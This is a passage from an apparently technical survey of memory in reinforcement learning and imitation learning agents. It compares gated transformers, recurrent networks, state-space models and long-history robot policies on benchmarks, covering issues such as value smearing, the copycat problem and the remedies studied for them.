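| LSTM, three layers | 99.3 ± 1.0 | 9.25 | 0% |
| Standard Transformer-XL | 5.0 ± 0.2 | 28.6 | 0% |
| Reordered normalization, no gates | 107.0 ± 1.2 | 28.6 | 16% |
| Reordered, gate on module output only | 112.8 ± 0.8 | 34.9 | 12% |
| Reordered, gate on module input only | 51.2 ± 13.2 | 34.9 | not reported |
| GTrXL, half width | 111.5 ± 0.6 | 22.4 | not reported |
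| GTrXL | 117.6 ± 0.3 | 66.4 | 0% |

Most of the improvement over the standard transformer came from reordering the normalization. The GRU-style gates prevented divergence and added about 11 points, or 4.5 in the half-width version, which has fewer parameters than the network without gates. Gating only the input hurt performance, as expected if the agent needs a clear path from the observation to the policy. The comparison with the LSTM is less controlled, because even the half-width transformer has more than twice as many parameters as the LSTM.

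The gated transformer outperformed the LSTM most on the DMLab-30 tasks that depend on memory, and did slightly better on the others. In another test, a robot had to discover a hidden sequence of number pads by trial and error and then repeat it. The LSTM did worse on every board size, even on the smallest and largest boards, where it received twice as much training.

Parisotto and colleagues tested the starting bias b in the maze task, with ten runs for each value. Agents with b = 2 learned much faster than those with b = 0. This fits the idea that agents should learn to react first. But a clear path through the layers also helps gradients reach the image network, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

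### Learning to store by predicting

The gated transformer still learns from reward alone, but Wayne and colleagues' agent, MERLIN, trains its memory by predicting and reconstructing observations. At each step, a predictor uses the memory to estimate a probability distribution over the next compressed state, z. When the observation arrives, the predictor corrects the estimate, draws zₜ from the corrected distribution and stores zₜ in a separate row of the memory. Other networks then use zₜ to reconstruct the image, the agent's velocity, any text instruction, the last action and the last reward.

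The training loss penalizes reconstruction errors and any gap between the predicted and corrected distributions. The policy can read the memory, but the gradient from the policy's loss does not flow into it. At every step, the agent therefore gets a training signal for what it stores, without waiting for a reward. At the start of a T-Maze, such an agent learns to encode the road sign because the sign is part of the image, even if it has never made a correct turn.

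However, an accurate reconstruction may use capacity on irrelevant details. MERLIN compresses about 10,000 input numbers to about 100, so it has to leave something out. Wayne and colleagues therefore also trained zₜ to predict the return. MERLIN performed best when neither predicting sensory input nor predicting the return dominated. Without the gradient from return prediction, the stored states were less sensitive to the pixels that showed the goal.

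MERLIN also adds information to a record after storing it. The row for step t receives a fading sum of later states:

[zₜ, (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t′−t) zₜ′], summed over t′ > t

If the agent passes a landmark and soon reaches a goal, the landmark's row then contains a trace of the goal as well.

In the card game Memory, the agent flips cards one at a time and scores when two successive cards match. An LSTM agent and an agent with an external memory, both trained only on reward, failed to solve it. MERLIN learned an optimal strategy, reading its record of the matching card just before flipping that card. In large 3D mazes, MERLIN returned to a goal more than twice as often per episode as the other agents. Storage alone wasn't enough, since the external-memory agent failed, but MERLIN also differed from that agent in other ways, including the fading sums.

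### Which combinations help

In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019) built an agent from separable parts and tested different combinations of those parts. Their Memory Recall Agent has an LSTM and a store of past records. When the store is full, each new record replaces the oldest. A record contains the encoded image p, the LSTM state v and a key k = W[p, v] + c, where W and c are learned. The agent retrieves the records whose keys are nearest to its query, averages their LSTM states with more weight on closer matches, and feeds the result into the LSTM.

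Gradients can't pass from a retrieved record into the networks that produced p and v, but they can reach W and c because the agent recomputes the keys of the records it retrieves. Fortunato and colleagues call this jumpy backpropagation because the gradient skips the steps between storage and retrieval. Removing it lowered performance on five of 13 tasks and made little difference on the others.

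A contrastive loss trains the encodings. The agent has to use its current LSTM state to distinguish the true encoding of a later image, typically 10 or 50 steps ahead, from encodings of other images. Unlike reconstruction, this doesn't require the agent to reproduce every pixel.

The table compares five versions of the agent. The first two rows show averages over all tasks, where 100 is human performance. The unseen tasks use new colors, images or positions and are larger or longer than any in training. The other rows show rewards in training, with the human score in the last column. All results come from three runs.

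| Task | LSTM | LSTM + store | LSTM + contrastive loss | LSTM + store + contrastive loss | LSTM + store + reconstruction | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, training | 73.0 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 82.2 | 100 |
| All, unseen | 35.6 | 45.8 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 100 |
| Match images to directions | 33.4 | 50.0 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Detect a change after a delay | 26.4 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 39.1 | 47.6 |
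| Spot the difference between two rooms | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Remember a digit, then its location | 37.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 3.0 | 50.0 |

The store alone was enough to match images to directions, a pure lookup task. It did not help with change detection, where the contrastive loss provided nearly all the benefit. Comparing two rooms required both the store and the loss. One likely reason is that the agent could retrieve the first room only if it had also learned to encode the objects in it.

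In the digit task, every addition lowered the score. With the store and reconstruction, it fell to 3.0, below the roughly 12.5 that choosing randomly among the four locations would earn. The experiment doesn't show why. On most navigation tasks, however, reconstruction was the better extra loss. With a visible goal in an unseen, larger arena, it raised the score to 12.5, compared with 3.4 for the contrastive loss, so the best choice of loss depended on the task.

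### Stale states and caches

A memory contains vectors that an earlier version of the network produced. After an update, the current network may no longer read them correctly. In the short T-Maze example, the query and the road sign's key were both (1, 1, 1, 1), which gave a score of 2. The corridor's key, (1, −1, 1, −1), scored 0. Suppose training multiplies the last number of every new query and key by −1. If the agent recomputes both keys, the scores stay the same. But if it keeps the old keys, the new query (1, 1, 1, −1) scores 1 against both, so the sign no longer scores higher than the corridor.

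The Memory Recall Agent searches with stored keys that were computed with old weights, even though it recomputes the keys of the records it finds. Fortunato and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments. Recurrent agents have a similar problem when they learn from replayed data. A training segment often begins in the middle of an episode, so the learner needs a recurrent state to start from. Starting from zero discards what the agent remembered from earlier in the episode, while a stored state was computed with old weights.

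One remedy is burn-in, where the learner first runs the current network over some earlier steps without training on them. This brings the state closer to what the current network would produce, but information about anything the agent saw before those steps still comes from the stored state. Recomputing the whole episode solves the problem but takes more computation. A transformer's cache can go stale in the same way, with many vectors to refresh instead of one.

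Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Memory Gym* that this may be a problem even for PPO, which uses only recent data. Their transformer agent collects 512 steps from each copy of the environment and then makes 24 updates, and an episode can span many of these rounds. With a window of 256 steps, only steps in the first half of each round can attend directly to activations from before the latest updates, but those activations may depend on still older ones. Pleines and colleagues did not test how much this matters.

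### POPGym and a rematch

In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) made a much broader comparison, testing 13 models on 15 environments at three levels of difficulty. The tasks include repeating earlier observations, card games, mazes and controlling a pendulum with some measurements hidden. All agents trained with PPO, mostly for 15 million steps and with three runs per setting. Each score is the average reward in the best training period, on a scale from −1 to 1.

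| Memory model | All tasks | Without mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| IndRNN, a simplified recurrent network | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network, with no gates | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Linear transformer (FART) | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Linear transformer (FWP) | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| Memory-free | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| State-space model (S4D) | −0.180 | −0.119 |

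Morad and colleagues conclude that the GRU is the best general-purpose memory and that success in supervised learning is a poor guide to success in reinforcement learning. But they limited every model's recurrent state to 256 numbers. The linear transformers store key-value pairs in a matrix, so the limit restricted them to a 16 × 16 matrix. A matrix of that size can hold at most 16 keys at right angles to one another, so records necessarily interfere once there are more than 16. Morad and colleagues argue that a larger matrix would have been unfair to the recurrent networks, because it could store every observation without compressing or forgetting anything.

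The benchmark's training settings were also chosen by trial and error on two of the environments, then used for all models. S4D often crashed because its weights exploded, which the paper suggests further tuning might fix. The benchmark did not include an ordinary softmax transformer, so its results don't apply to GTrXL.

In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) returned to five of the hardest tasks with S5, a relative of S4D. Both are state-space models, whose linear recurrence, like the LRU's, lets a computer combine many steps in parallel. A training batch may include the end of one episode and the start of the next, so Lu and colleagues added a reset flag that stops information from crossing the boundary.

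They also used a more common version of PPO, which starts from stored recurrent states. The POPGym version instead trains on complete episodes and adds a penalty for large changes in the policy. The table shows results on the hardest version of each task, with the original GRU scores for comparison.

| Task | S5, new PPO | GRU, new PPO | GRU, original PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
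| Balance a pole, noisy | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Swing up a pendulum, noisy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Repeat an earlier observation | 0.91 | −0.46 | −0.43 |

With the new PPO, S5 scored about the same as the GRU on the control tasks and far higher on the recall task, where the best model in the original study had scored 0.19. S5 also ran more than six times as fast. However, the GRU in the original study scored higher than S5 on three of the five tasks. Changing the implementation lowered the GRU's score on those three tasks by 0.05 to 0.12 points, about as much as the largest difference there between S5 and the GRU under the new PPO.

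The new study also matched parameter count instead of state size. It shows that S4D's poor result was not a limit of state-space models in general, but it leaves open whether S5 would beat the GRU across all of POPGym.

S5 also performed better than the GRU when episodes ran longer than in training. In another experiment, each training episode consisted of 16 attempts at the pole-balancing task, with the observations and actions scrambled differently in each episode. When the test ran for 32 attempts, S5 still performed well, while the GRU had apparently overfit to the training length.

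### Finite and endless tasks

Pleines and colleagues built three tasks, each with a finite version and an endless version that continues for as long as the agent succeeds. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees ten movement commands and must carry them out in order. In Mystery Path, it must follow an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it falls off. In Searing Spotlights, it must keep track of its position in the dark while avoiding spotlights and collecting a coin.

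They compared a GRU with a Transformer-XL that used the reordered normalization but no gates. The transformer completed an average of 56% of each finite task without a reconstruction loss and 99% with it, while the GRU completed 83% without the loss and 82% with it. The transformer depended on the extra loss, as Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchical memory had.

The GRU outperformed the transformer on all three endless tasks. It visited 26 path tiles to the transformer's 20 and collected 23.9 coins to its 6.7. In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the GRU executed about 115 commands at its peak, while the transformer averaged 17.

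The last comparison makes the difference in memory look larger than it is. In each round, the agent sees one new command and then repeats the whole list from the beginning. The scores must count every repetition, because each command takes 24 steps and the reported episodes lasted just over 3,000 steps for the GRU and 400 for the transformer. The GRU's 115 executions therefore correspond to a list of about 15 commands, and the transformer's 17 to a list of about 6. In the finite version, the transformer with reconstruction had remembered ten.

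In the endless version, the agent can also remember earlier commands by copying its own actions from the previous round, as Pleines and colleagues point out. Each repetition may help a GRU refresh its state. The endless version starts with a single command, which makes early learning easier.

Pleines and colleagues tried several explanations for the transformer's low score:

- Larger networks and longer windows did not close the gap, and a GRU with slightly fewer parameters than the transformer still won easily. A 256-step window already covers the previous round for lists of about ten commands, so its length can't explain why the agent stopped at six.
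- A slower decay of the learning rate raised the number of executed commands from 16 to 25. Training the agent to predict the correct next position, which the environment normally keeps hidden, raised it to 36.
- Adding the time step to the query raised it only to 18. All three changes together reached 47, which corresponds to a list of nine or ten commands.
- Two other position codes brought no notable improvement on average, though individual runs ranged from 16 to 56 commands.

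The gains from a better training signal show that the network had the capacity to remember more. Much of the problem was therefore in the training, but these experiments don't identify a single cause.

In Searing Spotlights, a smaller detail had an even larger effect: whether PPO's advantage estimates were rescaled. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected, and many implementations rescale these estimates within each batch. Here, the raw advantages were around 0.0002, and rescaling stretched some to more than 5, which made the updates too large. In a version with everything visible, turning off the rescaling raised the GRU's success rate from 43% to 100%. This ruled out the group's earlier suspicion that the main cause was moving spotlights confusing recurrent networks.

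Pleines and colleagues also tried GTrXL and an LSTM on the finite tasks without tuning them. GTrXL completed only 2.1 to 2.8 of the ten commands in Mortar Mayhem, and the LSTM completed 2.2. Pleines and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these scores, but the scores do show that a transformer with gates can still perform poorly without tuning.

### How the rankings have changed

Fast and Forgetful Memory soon overtook the GRU, which had led on POPGym, and the AMAGO transformer, with a different learning algorithm, did far better on recall tasks. By 2026, S5 was among the strongest models for short recall and rewriting tasks in Shchendrigin and colleagues' October study, where the gated transformer also did better than it had in January.

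The length of the training window also affects the ranking of memory models, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' object-search experiments. A ranking therefore applies to a particular combination of memory model, learning algorithm, settings and task length. If a study tunes one model and uses default settings for another, or tests only at the training length, the ranking may change when someone repeats the study.

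Wang and colleagues' work with frozen random networks suggests that an agent may not need to learn what to write for many recall tasks. In the T-Maze calculation, freezing the recurrence is like starting with a high p, which gives q a strong learning signal from the beginning. Freezing also removes one source of stale states, because the recurrence never changes.

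## When memory lowers performance

An agent with a memory model can perform worse than one without. In the original POPGym comparison, the state-space model S4D scored below the memory-free agent. A low score like this has at least two possible causes. The memory may fail to recover the hidden information, or it may make the policy harder to train, in which case the agent would do badly even if it could see everything. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tell these causes apart in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* by training the same agents on pairs of games that differ only in what the agent sees.

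### Paired games

POPGym Arcade contains ten simple video games at three levels of difficulty, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version. Both versions have the same rules, the same five actions and the same image size. In BattleShip, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The full version marks every earlier hit and miss, while the partial version shows only the mark under the cursor. In Navigator, the agent has to reach a treasure without touching any explosives. The partial version shows the treasure and the explosives at the first step, and after that only the agent's position. In the partial version of Breakout, the ball is invisible while it falls.

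In principle, the history always contains enough information to reconstruct the full view, so an ideal agent would score about the same whether it could see the whole board or had to remember it. Five people who played the easy level of Navigator averaged 0.94 in both cases, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent with a Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) averaged 0.91 when it could see the whole board, but only 0.44 when it had to remember it.

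Wang and colleagues trained seven memory models with five random seeds each. Five appeared in earlier sections: the LRU, the GRU, Gated DeltaNet, a linear transformer and a softmax transformer. The other two are MinGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates depend only on the current input, and a test-time training layer (TTT), which updates some of its own weights at every step. The main experiments use PQN, a form of Q-learning without a replay buffer. A skip connection carries the current observation around the memory model, so the policy can ignore the memory when it isn't useful.

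### Memory Bias and Observability Gap

The pairs make it possible to split an agent's return into parts. Let J stand for the average return.

Memory Bias = J(memory agent, full view) − J(memory-free agent, full view)

Observability Gap = J(memory agent, full view) − J(memory agent, partial view)

An agent that sees the full state has nothing to remember, so any difference between the two agents in the first formula must come from side effects of the memory model, such as extra parameters or harder training. A negative bias means that the memory model lowers the return. The gap is the return that the same memory agent loses when it has to infer the state from its observations.

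Suppose agents A and B both score 0.55 with a partial view, so comparing their returns shows no difference. With a full view, A scores 0.70, B scores 0.62 and a memory-free agent scores 0.80. A has a bias of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 and a gap of 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, while B has a bias of −0.18 and a gap of 0.07. A loses more from having to recover what it can't see, whereas most of B's loss occurs even when nothing is hidden.

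Rearranging the two definitions gives

J(memory agent, partial view) = J(memory-free agent, full view) + Bias − Gap

For A, this is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.55, and for B it is 0.80 − 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.55.

### The measured values

MinGRU and Gated DeltaNet are a real example. With a partial view, MinGRU scored 0.471 and Gated DeltaNet scored 0.469, but Gated DeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 more negative. The table shows averages over all games and levels for five of the memory models, calculated from Wang and colleagues' per-game returns. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

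| Memory model | Full view | Partial view | Memory Bias | Observability Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.44 | – | – |
| LRU | 0.66 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| MinGRU | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Transformer | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| TTT | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.01 |

TTT has the smallest gap only because it performed badly with both views, so a small gap is a good result only if the bias is also small.

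The transformer and TTT scored below the memory-free agent even with a partial view, where memory should help. However, this result depends on Tetris, where every memory model scored almost as low as possible and the memory-free agent did much better. Without Tetris, the transformer, TTT and the memory-free agent all score about 0.45 with a partial view, and the LRU's bias changes from −0.01 to +0.02. The Tetris results also look odd because the memory-free agent's average scores are identical to two decimals in both versions at all three levels, although the partial version hides every block that has landed.

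The effect of memory also varies between games, which averages don't show. In Skittles, the agent dodges falling blocks that flicker in and out of view. On the easy level with a partial view, five of the seven memory models scored lower than the memory-free agent, and only the LRU and the GRU scored higher. In NoisyPole, where the agent balances a pole despite random disturbances, memory helped even with a full view. On the hard level, the memory-free agent scored 0.70 and the memory models scored between 0.86 and 0.97. Hiding information can also raise the return. On the hard level of BattleShip, the LRU scored 0.47 with a full view and 0.60 with a partial one.

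The transformer performed poorly partly because of the experimental setup. Unlike the recurrent models, it couldn't carry information from one batch of training data to the next, which hurts it in games that need a long memory. But that can't explain its negative bias, since the current image shows everything the agent needs when nothing is hidden. On the hard level of Navigator with a full view, the transformer scored −0.49 and the memory-free agent scored 0.94.

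Tuning may explain some of the bias. Wang and colleagues chose one group of training settings by testing the memory-free agent, MinGRU, the LRU and the linear transformer. Those tests did not include the three models with the most negative biases in the table. But they also left out the GRU, which scored 0.90 on the hard level of Navigator with a full view, while the linear transformer, which they included, scored −0.45. Wang and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of memory models.

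### Larger memories

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of memory layers and the size of the recurrent state in BattleShip and MineSweeper, with three seeds per setting. Larger memory models tended to have smaller gaps and more negative biases. Adding layers beyond a certain point made the bias worse, and enlarging the recurrent state reduced the gap.

They suggest that a small state forces the memory to treat different histories as the same, while a deep memory model is harder to optimize. If so, agent A in the example would benefit from a larger memory and agent B from a smaller one. This is a reasonable starting point for tuning, but it rests on two grid games, and the trade-off was only approximate. The agent's return with a partial view changes by the sum of the two effects, so if a larger memory reduces the gap by 0.05 but lowers the bias by 0.08, that return falls by 0.03.

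### Value smearing

To find out what might cause a negative bias, Wang and colleagues measured how much each past observation affects the agent's current value estimates. They take the gradient of the estimates at step n with respect to every pixel of an earlier image oₜ, add up the absolute values, and divide by the total for all images up to step n:

δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(ŝₙ, a)/∂oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(ŝₙ, a)/∂oᵢ‖₁

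Here ŝₙ is the output of the memory model, and Q(ŝₙ, a) is the estimated value of action a. If four images have gradients of size 1, 1, 2 and 6, their shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Episodes differ in length, so Wang and colleagues rescale time to run from 0 to 1 in each episode, then average the shares over many episodes. They call the result the recall density.

When the current image shows everything, the true value of an action doesn't depend on earlier images, so the last image should have all the density. But in every fully observable game, images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share of it. This was true of all the memory models, including the transformer, despite the skip connection. In some cases, the value estimates depended on images of a nearly empty board that revealed only what the agent had done earlier. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing.

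The experiments ruled out several explanations. The LRU and GRU agents had finished learning, and their scores varied little between seeds, so unstable training is not the reason. Smearing also appeared with PPO, and with DQN in the three games tested. An LRU agent that learned to predict only the next reward in CartPole still relied on old images, so the difficulty of estimating long-run returns can't be the whole cause.

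The recall density is a limited measure because it gives shares rather than absolute sizes, so many tiny effects can add up to a large share. If the current image has a gradient of size 1 and 100 earlier images each have a gradient of size 0.01, the earlier images together get half of the density. Like the saliency maps discussed earlier, a gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. A small effect on the value estimates may never change which action has the highest estimate.

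Value estimates can still be accurate in familiar situations despite smearing. A ball's earlier positions help predict where it is now, so a network can estimate the value well from a mixture of old and new images. The mixture becomes unreliable when the old and new images are no longer related in the usual way. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the networks have overfitted to the histories their own policies produce. They also suggest smearing as one possible cause of negative Memory Bias, but acknowledge that they have not shown this.

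### How one odd frame can disturb later actions

Wang and colleagues found that a single noisy image can change the later choices of an agent that relies a little on every past image. They added noise to one image in a recorded episode and ran the trained agent over the altered recording. In CartPole, the noise still changed the agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. They call this effect recurrent state contamination.

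The image network could have caused part of the effect, since it had never processed such noise before. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they kept every image intact and shuffled the first few images of the episode. Each image was familiar and only the order was unusual, so any effect had to come from the memory. The agent's later value estimates and actions changed again.

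For the LRU, the persistence follows from the update rule. Suppose a layer receives x′ instead of x at one step and the correct inputs after that. Since the layer multiplies its state by the same matrix Λ at every step, the error in the state k steps later is

h′ − h = Λᵏ B(x′ − x)

This formula doesn't depend on later observations, so good ones can't make the error fade faster. If an entry of Λ has size 0.99, 37% of the error remains after 100 steps. The same entry would preserve 37% of a useful cue, such as the sign in a T-Maze. A GRU can erase a corrupted value by closing a gate, but it has to learn when to do so, just as it has to learn to discard an outdated cue.

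The evidence for contamination comes mostly from recurrent models. The noise tests cover the LRU, the GRU and the linear transformer, whose matrix is also a recurrent state. The only evidence for the ordinary transformer is one shuffling test in CartPole, which shows that an unusual history can disturb it too, but not how long the disturbance lasts or how a single noisy image would affect it.

There are reasons to expect a difference. A transformer can give the record of a bad image a low weight, and the record eventually leaves the window, although records in the deeper layers may still contain traces of it. But the record doesn't fade while it is in the window, and it may get a high weight if its key happens to match a query well.

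All these tests use recorded episodes, so they show that the agent would choose differently but don't measure how much reward it would lose. An agent balancing a pole might correct one wrong push at the next step, while a wrong move next to the explosives in Navigator would end the episode.

### Copying the last action

Researchers found a similar problem earlier in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. In the simplest method, behavioral cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. Several driving studies found that networks with access to past observations predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse.

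De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace this to networks confusing cause and effect. In their example, a camera in a car films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this video can predict braking well by looking at the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the network never starts braking. Past observations can mislead a network in the same way, because they reveal what the expert was doing a moment ago.

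In an earlier study, two driving networks with the same architecture learned in a realistic video game. One of them also received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with history had lower prediction error on recordings it had never seen, which rules out ordinary overfitting. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five simple control tasks and games. The agents then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely.

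*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the most common form of this the copycat problem. For example, in a 200-step recording, a car might wait at a red light for 100 steps and then drive for 100. A network that always repeats the expert's previous action is right at 198 of the 199 steps that have a previous action. Its only mistake is when the light turns green, so on the road it would never start driving.

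Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In each of six simulated robot tasks with hidden velocities, the network predicted the imitators' actions more accurately than the expert's. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. In the HalfCheetah running task, some imitators never started to move.

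Their remedy trains the network against an adversary that learns to predict the expert's previous action from the network's internal features. The network learns features that make this prediction difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would do harm, because the next action is often similar. The adversary therefore also receives the next action as input, so the network learns to remove only the information that the two actions don't share. A further penalty limits how much information the features contain overall. The table shows average rewards over five runs.

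| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Even without the remedy, the extra frame raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, so copying reduced the benefit of history here but rarely eliminated it. With the adversary alone, the Hopper agent's error in predicting the expert's next action rose about tenfold while its reward more than doubled, so a designer choosing between these agents by prediction error would have picked the one with the lower reward.

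As with value smearing, an imitator's network relies on parts of the past that predict well along familiar histories but mislead it elsewhere. But an imitator never experiences the consequences of its mistakes during training, whereas a reinforcement learning agent that fails to move gets a low reward and can learn from it. That makes it more surprising that Wang and colleagues found smearing in agents that learned from their own experience.

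### Robots with longer histories

Later work suggests that copying is only one of several ways history can lower performance. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the copying test with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. Older policies that output a single best guess copied too much. The diffusion policies had the opposite problem. Their actions depended less on the previous action than the expert's did.

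Torne and colleagues therefore train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. This is nearly the opposite of Wen and colleagues' remedy, which hides information about the past action. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, Torne and colleagues' policy had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy that had history but wasn't trained to predict past actions almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

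In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that this remedy works only on some tasks. The table shows the success rates they reported on a two-armed robot.

| Task | Current image only | History | History and past actions | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Scoop marshmallows twice | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
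| Sort and rebuild a stack | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Plain history lowered the success rate on two of the four tasks. The round percentages for the marshmallow task suggest about 20 trials per policy, which would make the drop there only three trials. But the robot's behavior also pointed to a problem with history. It sometimes carried out the whole dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

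Mark and colleagues blame the limited range of histories in the demonstrations. If a robot makes ten attempts to scoop and each can succeed or fail, there are 1,024 possible histories, and skilled demonstrators produce very few of them. Only the number of successes matters for deciding what to do next, and that number has just eleven possible values.

In a simulated task where the robot enters a password on a keypad, the policy was also trained to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is exactly what it needed to remember. It got better at this on new demonstrations, but in its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Even the right prediction target can do harm if the policy learns it only from expert histories. The reconstruction and prediction losses that helped agents in earlier sections had an advantage because those agents trained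 on their own histories.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argue that long histories are less harmful than such results suggest. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task and the amount of training data. On two tasks that don't require memory, long histories lowered success when there were few demonstrations, but the drop shrank with more demonstrations. On a third, lifting an object, there was no drop.

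In one memory task, a robot pushes a block to the center of a table and later has to return it to where it started. With few demonstrations, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones, even though the task can't be solved reliably without memory. When the long-history policies did manage to push the block back to one of the possible starting places, they usually chose the right one, so they had learned what to remember but failed at pushing.

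The architecture also made a large difference. The transformer-based diffusion network that Torne and colleagues had used failed on many tasks with long histories, while a convolutional network that used attention to read past observations did much better, especially with little data. Some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to history may therefore have come from the network. Mark and colleagues also found that more data helps. In the mug task, plain history matched their method once they added enough demonstrations.

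### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to hide part of the history at random during training. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), one driving system hides the car's past positions in half of its training examples. The evidence that this helps is weak. In Wen and colleagues' tests, randomly dropping parts of past observations gave lower rewards than plain two-frame imitation on five of six robots.

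De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tested which subset earned the most reward. A few dozen episodes were enough to find the right inputs in two simple control tasks. However, the method needs access to the environment, and it works best when each input number describes a separate feature of the world, which is rarely true of camera images. Wen and colleagues' adversary needs only recordings, but it had not yet significantly improved results on images.

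The key-frame method in Mark and colleagues' table directly addresses the lack of varied histories. A vision-language model checks the camera images about once a second for events such as a successful scoop. The policy receives only the current image and the frames where such an event began, so its input contains no record of failed attempts. This method had the highest success rate on all four tasks. But someone has to define the relevant events for each task, and each check takes three to five seconds. If the model misclassifies an empty gripper as a successful scoop, the robot stops too early.

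Predicting longer stretches of future actions also helps. Mark and colleagues' policies did much better when trained to predict 50 actions at a time instead of 10, even if the robot carried out only the first 10 before predicting again. This is probably because repeating the last action is a good guess for the next step but a poor one for the next 50.

Agarwal and colleagues vary the length of the history during training, so that the policy also learns to act on short histories. With few demonstrations, this raised the success rate to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best policy with a fixed long history, depending on the task. With more demonstrations, it did not reduce performance. The method needs little extra compute and no knowledge of the task, but the evidence comes from a single study.

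Researchers still disagree about past-action prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' policies all predicted past actions, but some still failed. Agarwal and colleagues also found that part of Torne and colleagues' success came from freezing the image network after training it on short histories, which Torne and colleagues had presented only as a way to save time. Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing the image network made policies with history considerably worse. As of November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes this family of problems as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Researchers also disagree about whether the problems arise because policies confuse cause and effect or simply because their own mistakes lead them into unfamiliar situations.

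There is less evidence for reinforcement learning agents. The skip connection in Wang and colleagues' agents let the policy easily ignore the memory, but smearing still occurred. They suggest that learning to predict the next state might prevent it, but in their only related test, training the agent to predict the next reward did not. A natural way to adapt the robotics results would be to train on more varied histories, for instance by occasionally corrupting or shortening them, but none of these studies tests whether this reduces smearing or contamination.

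If the task runs in a simulator that can reveal the hidden state, a designer can estimate both quantities by training the memory agent with each view and a memory-free agent with the full view. Wang and colleagues' results on model size then suggest whether to try a smaller or a larger memory. Each of the three setups needs several seeds, because some differences between seeds were larger than the effects in question. For example, MinGRU's score on the hard level of Navigator with a full view was 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.45.

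## Agents that keep memory as tokens or text

Agents built on language models can keep their memories as text, such as a running summary or a list of notes. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can attend to at once.

The simplest approach is to keep the whole history in the context and use attention for all the addressing. An agent can instead keep rewriting a short summary. The summary is always in the context, so the agent doesn't have to search for it, but the agent can use only the information it kept at each rewrite. A third option is to keep notes in an external store. A separate embedding model turns each note and each query into a vector, and the agent receives the notes whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Attention then selects the relevant parts of those notes.

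Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write better summaries, edit its notes or use them better. The embedding model usually stays fixed. Many agents with external notes are not trained with rewards and improve only by adding to the store.

### Summary tokens

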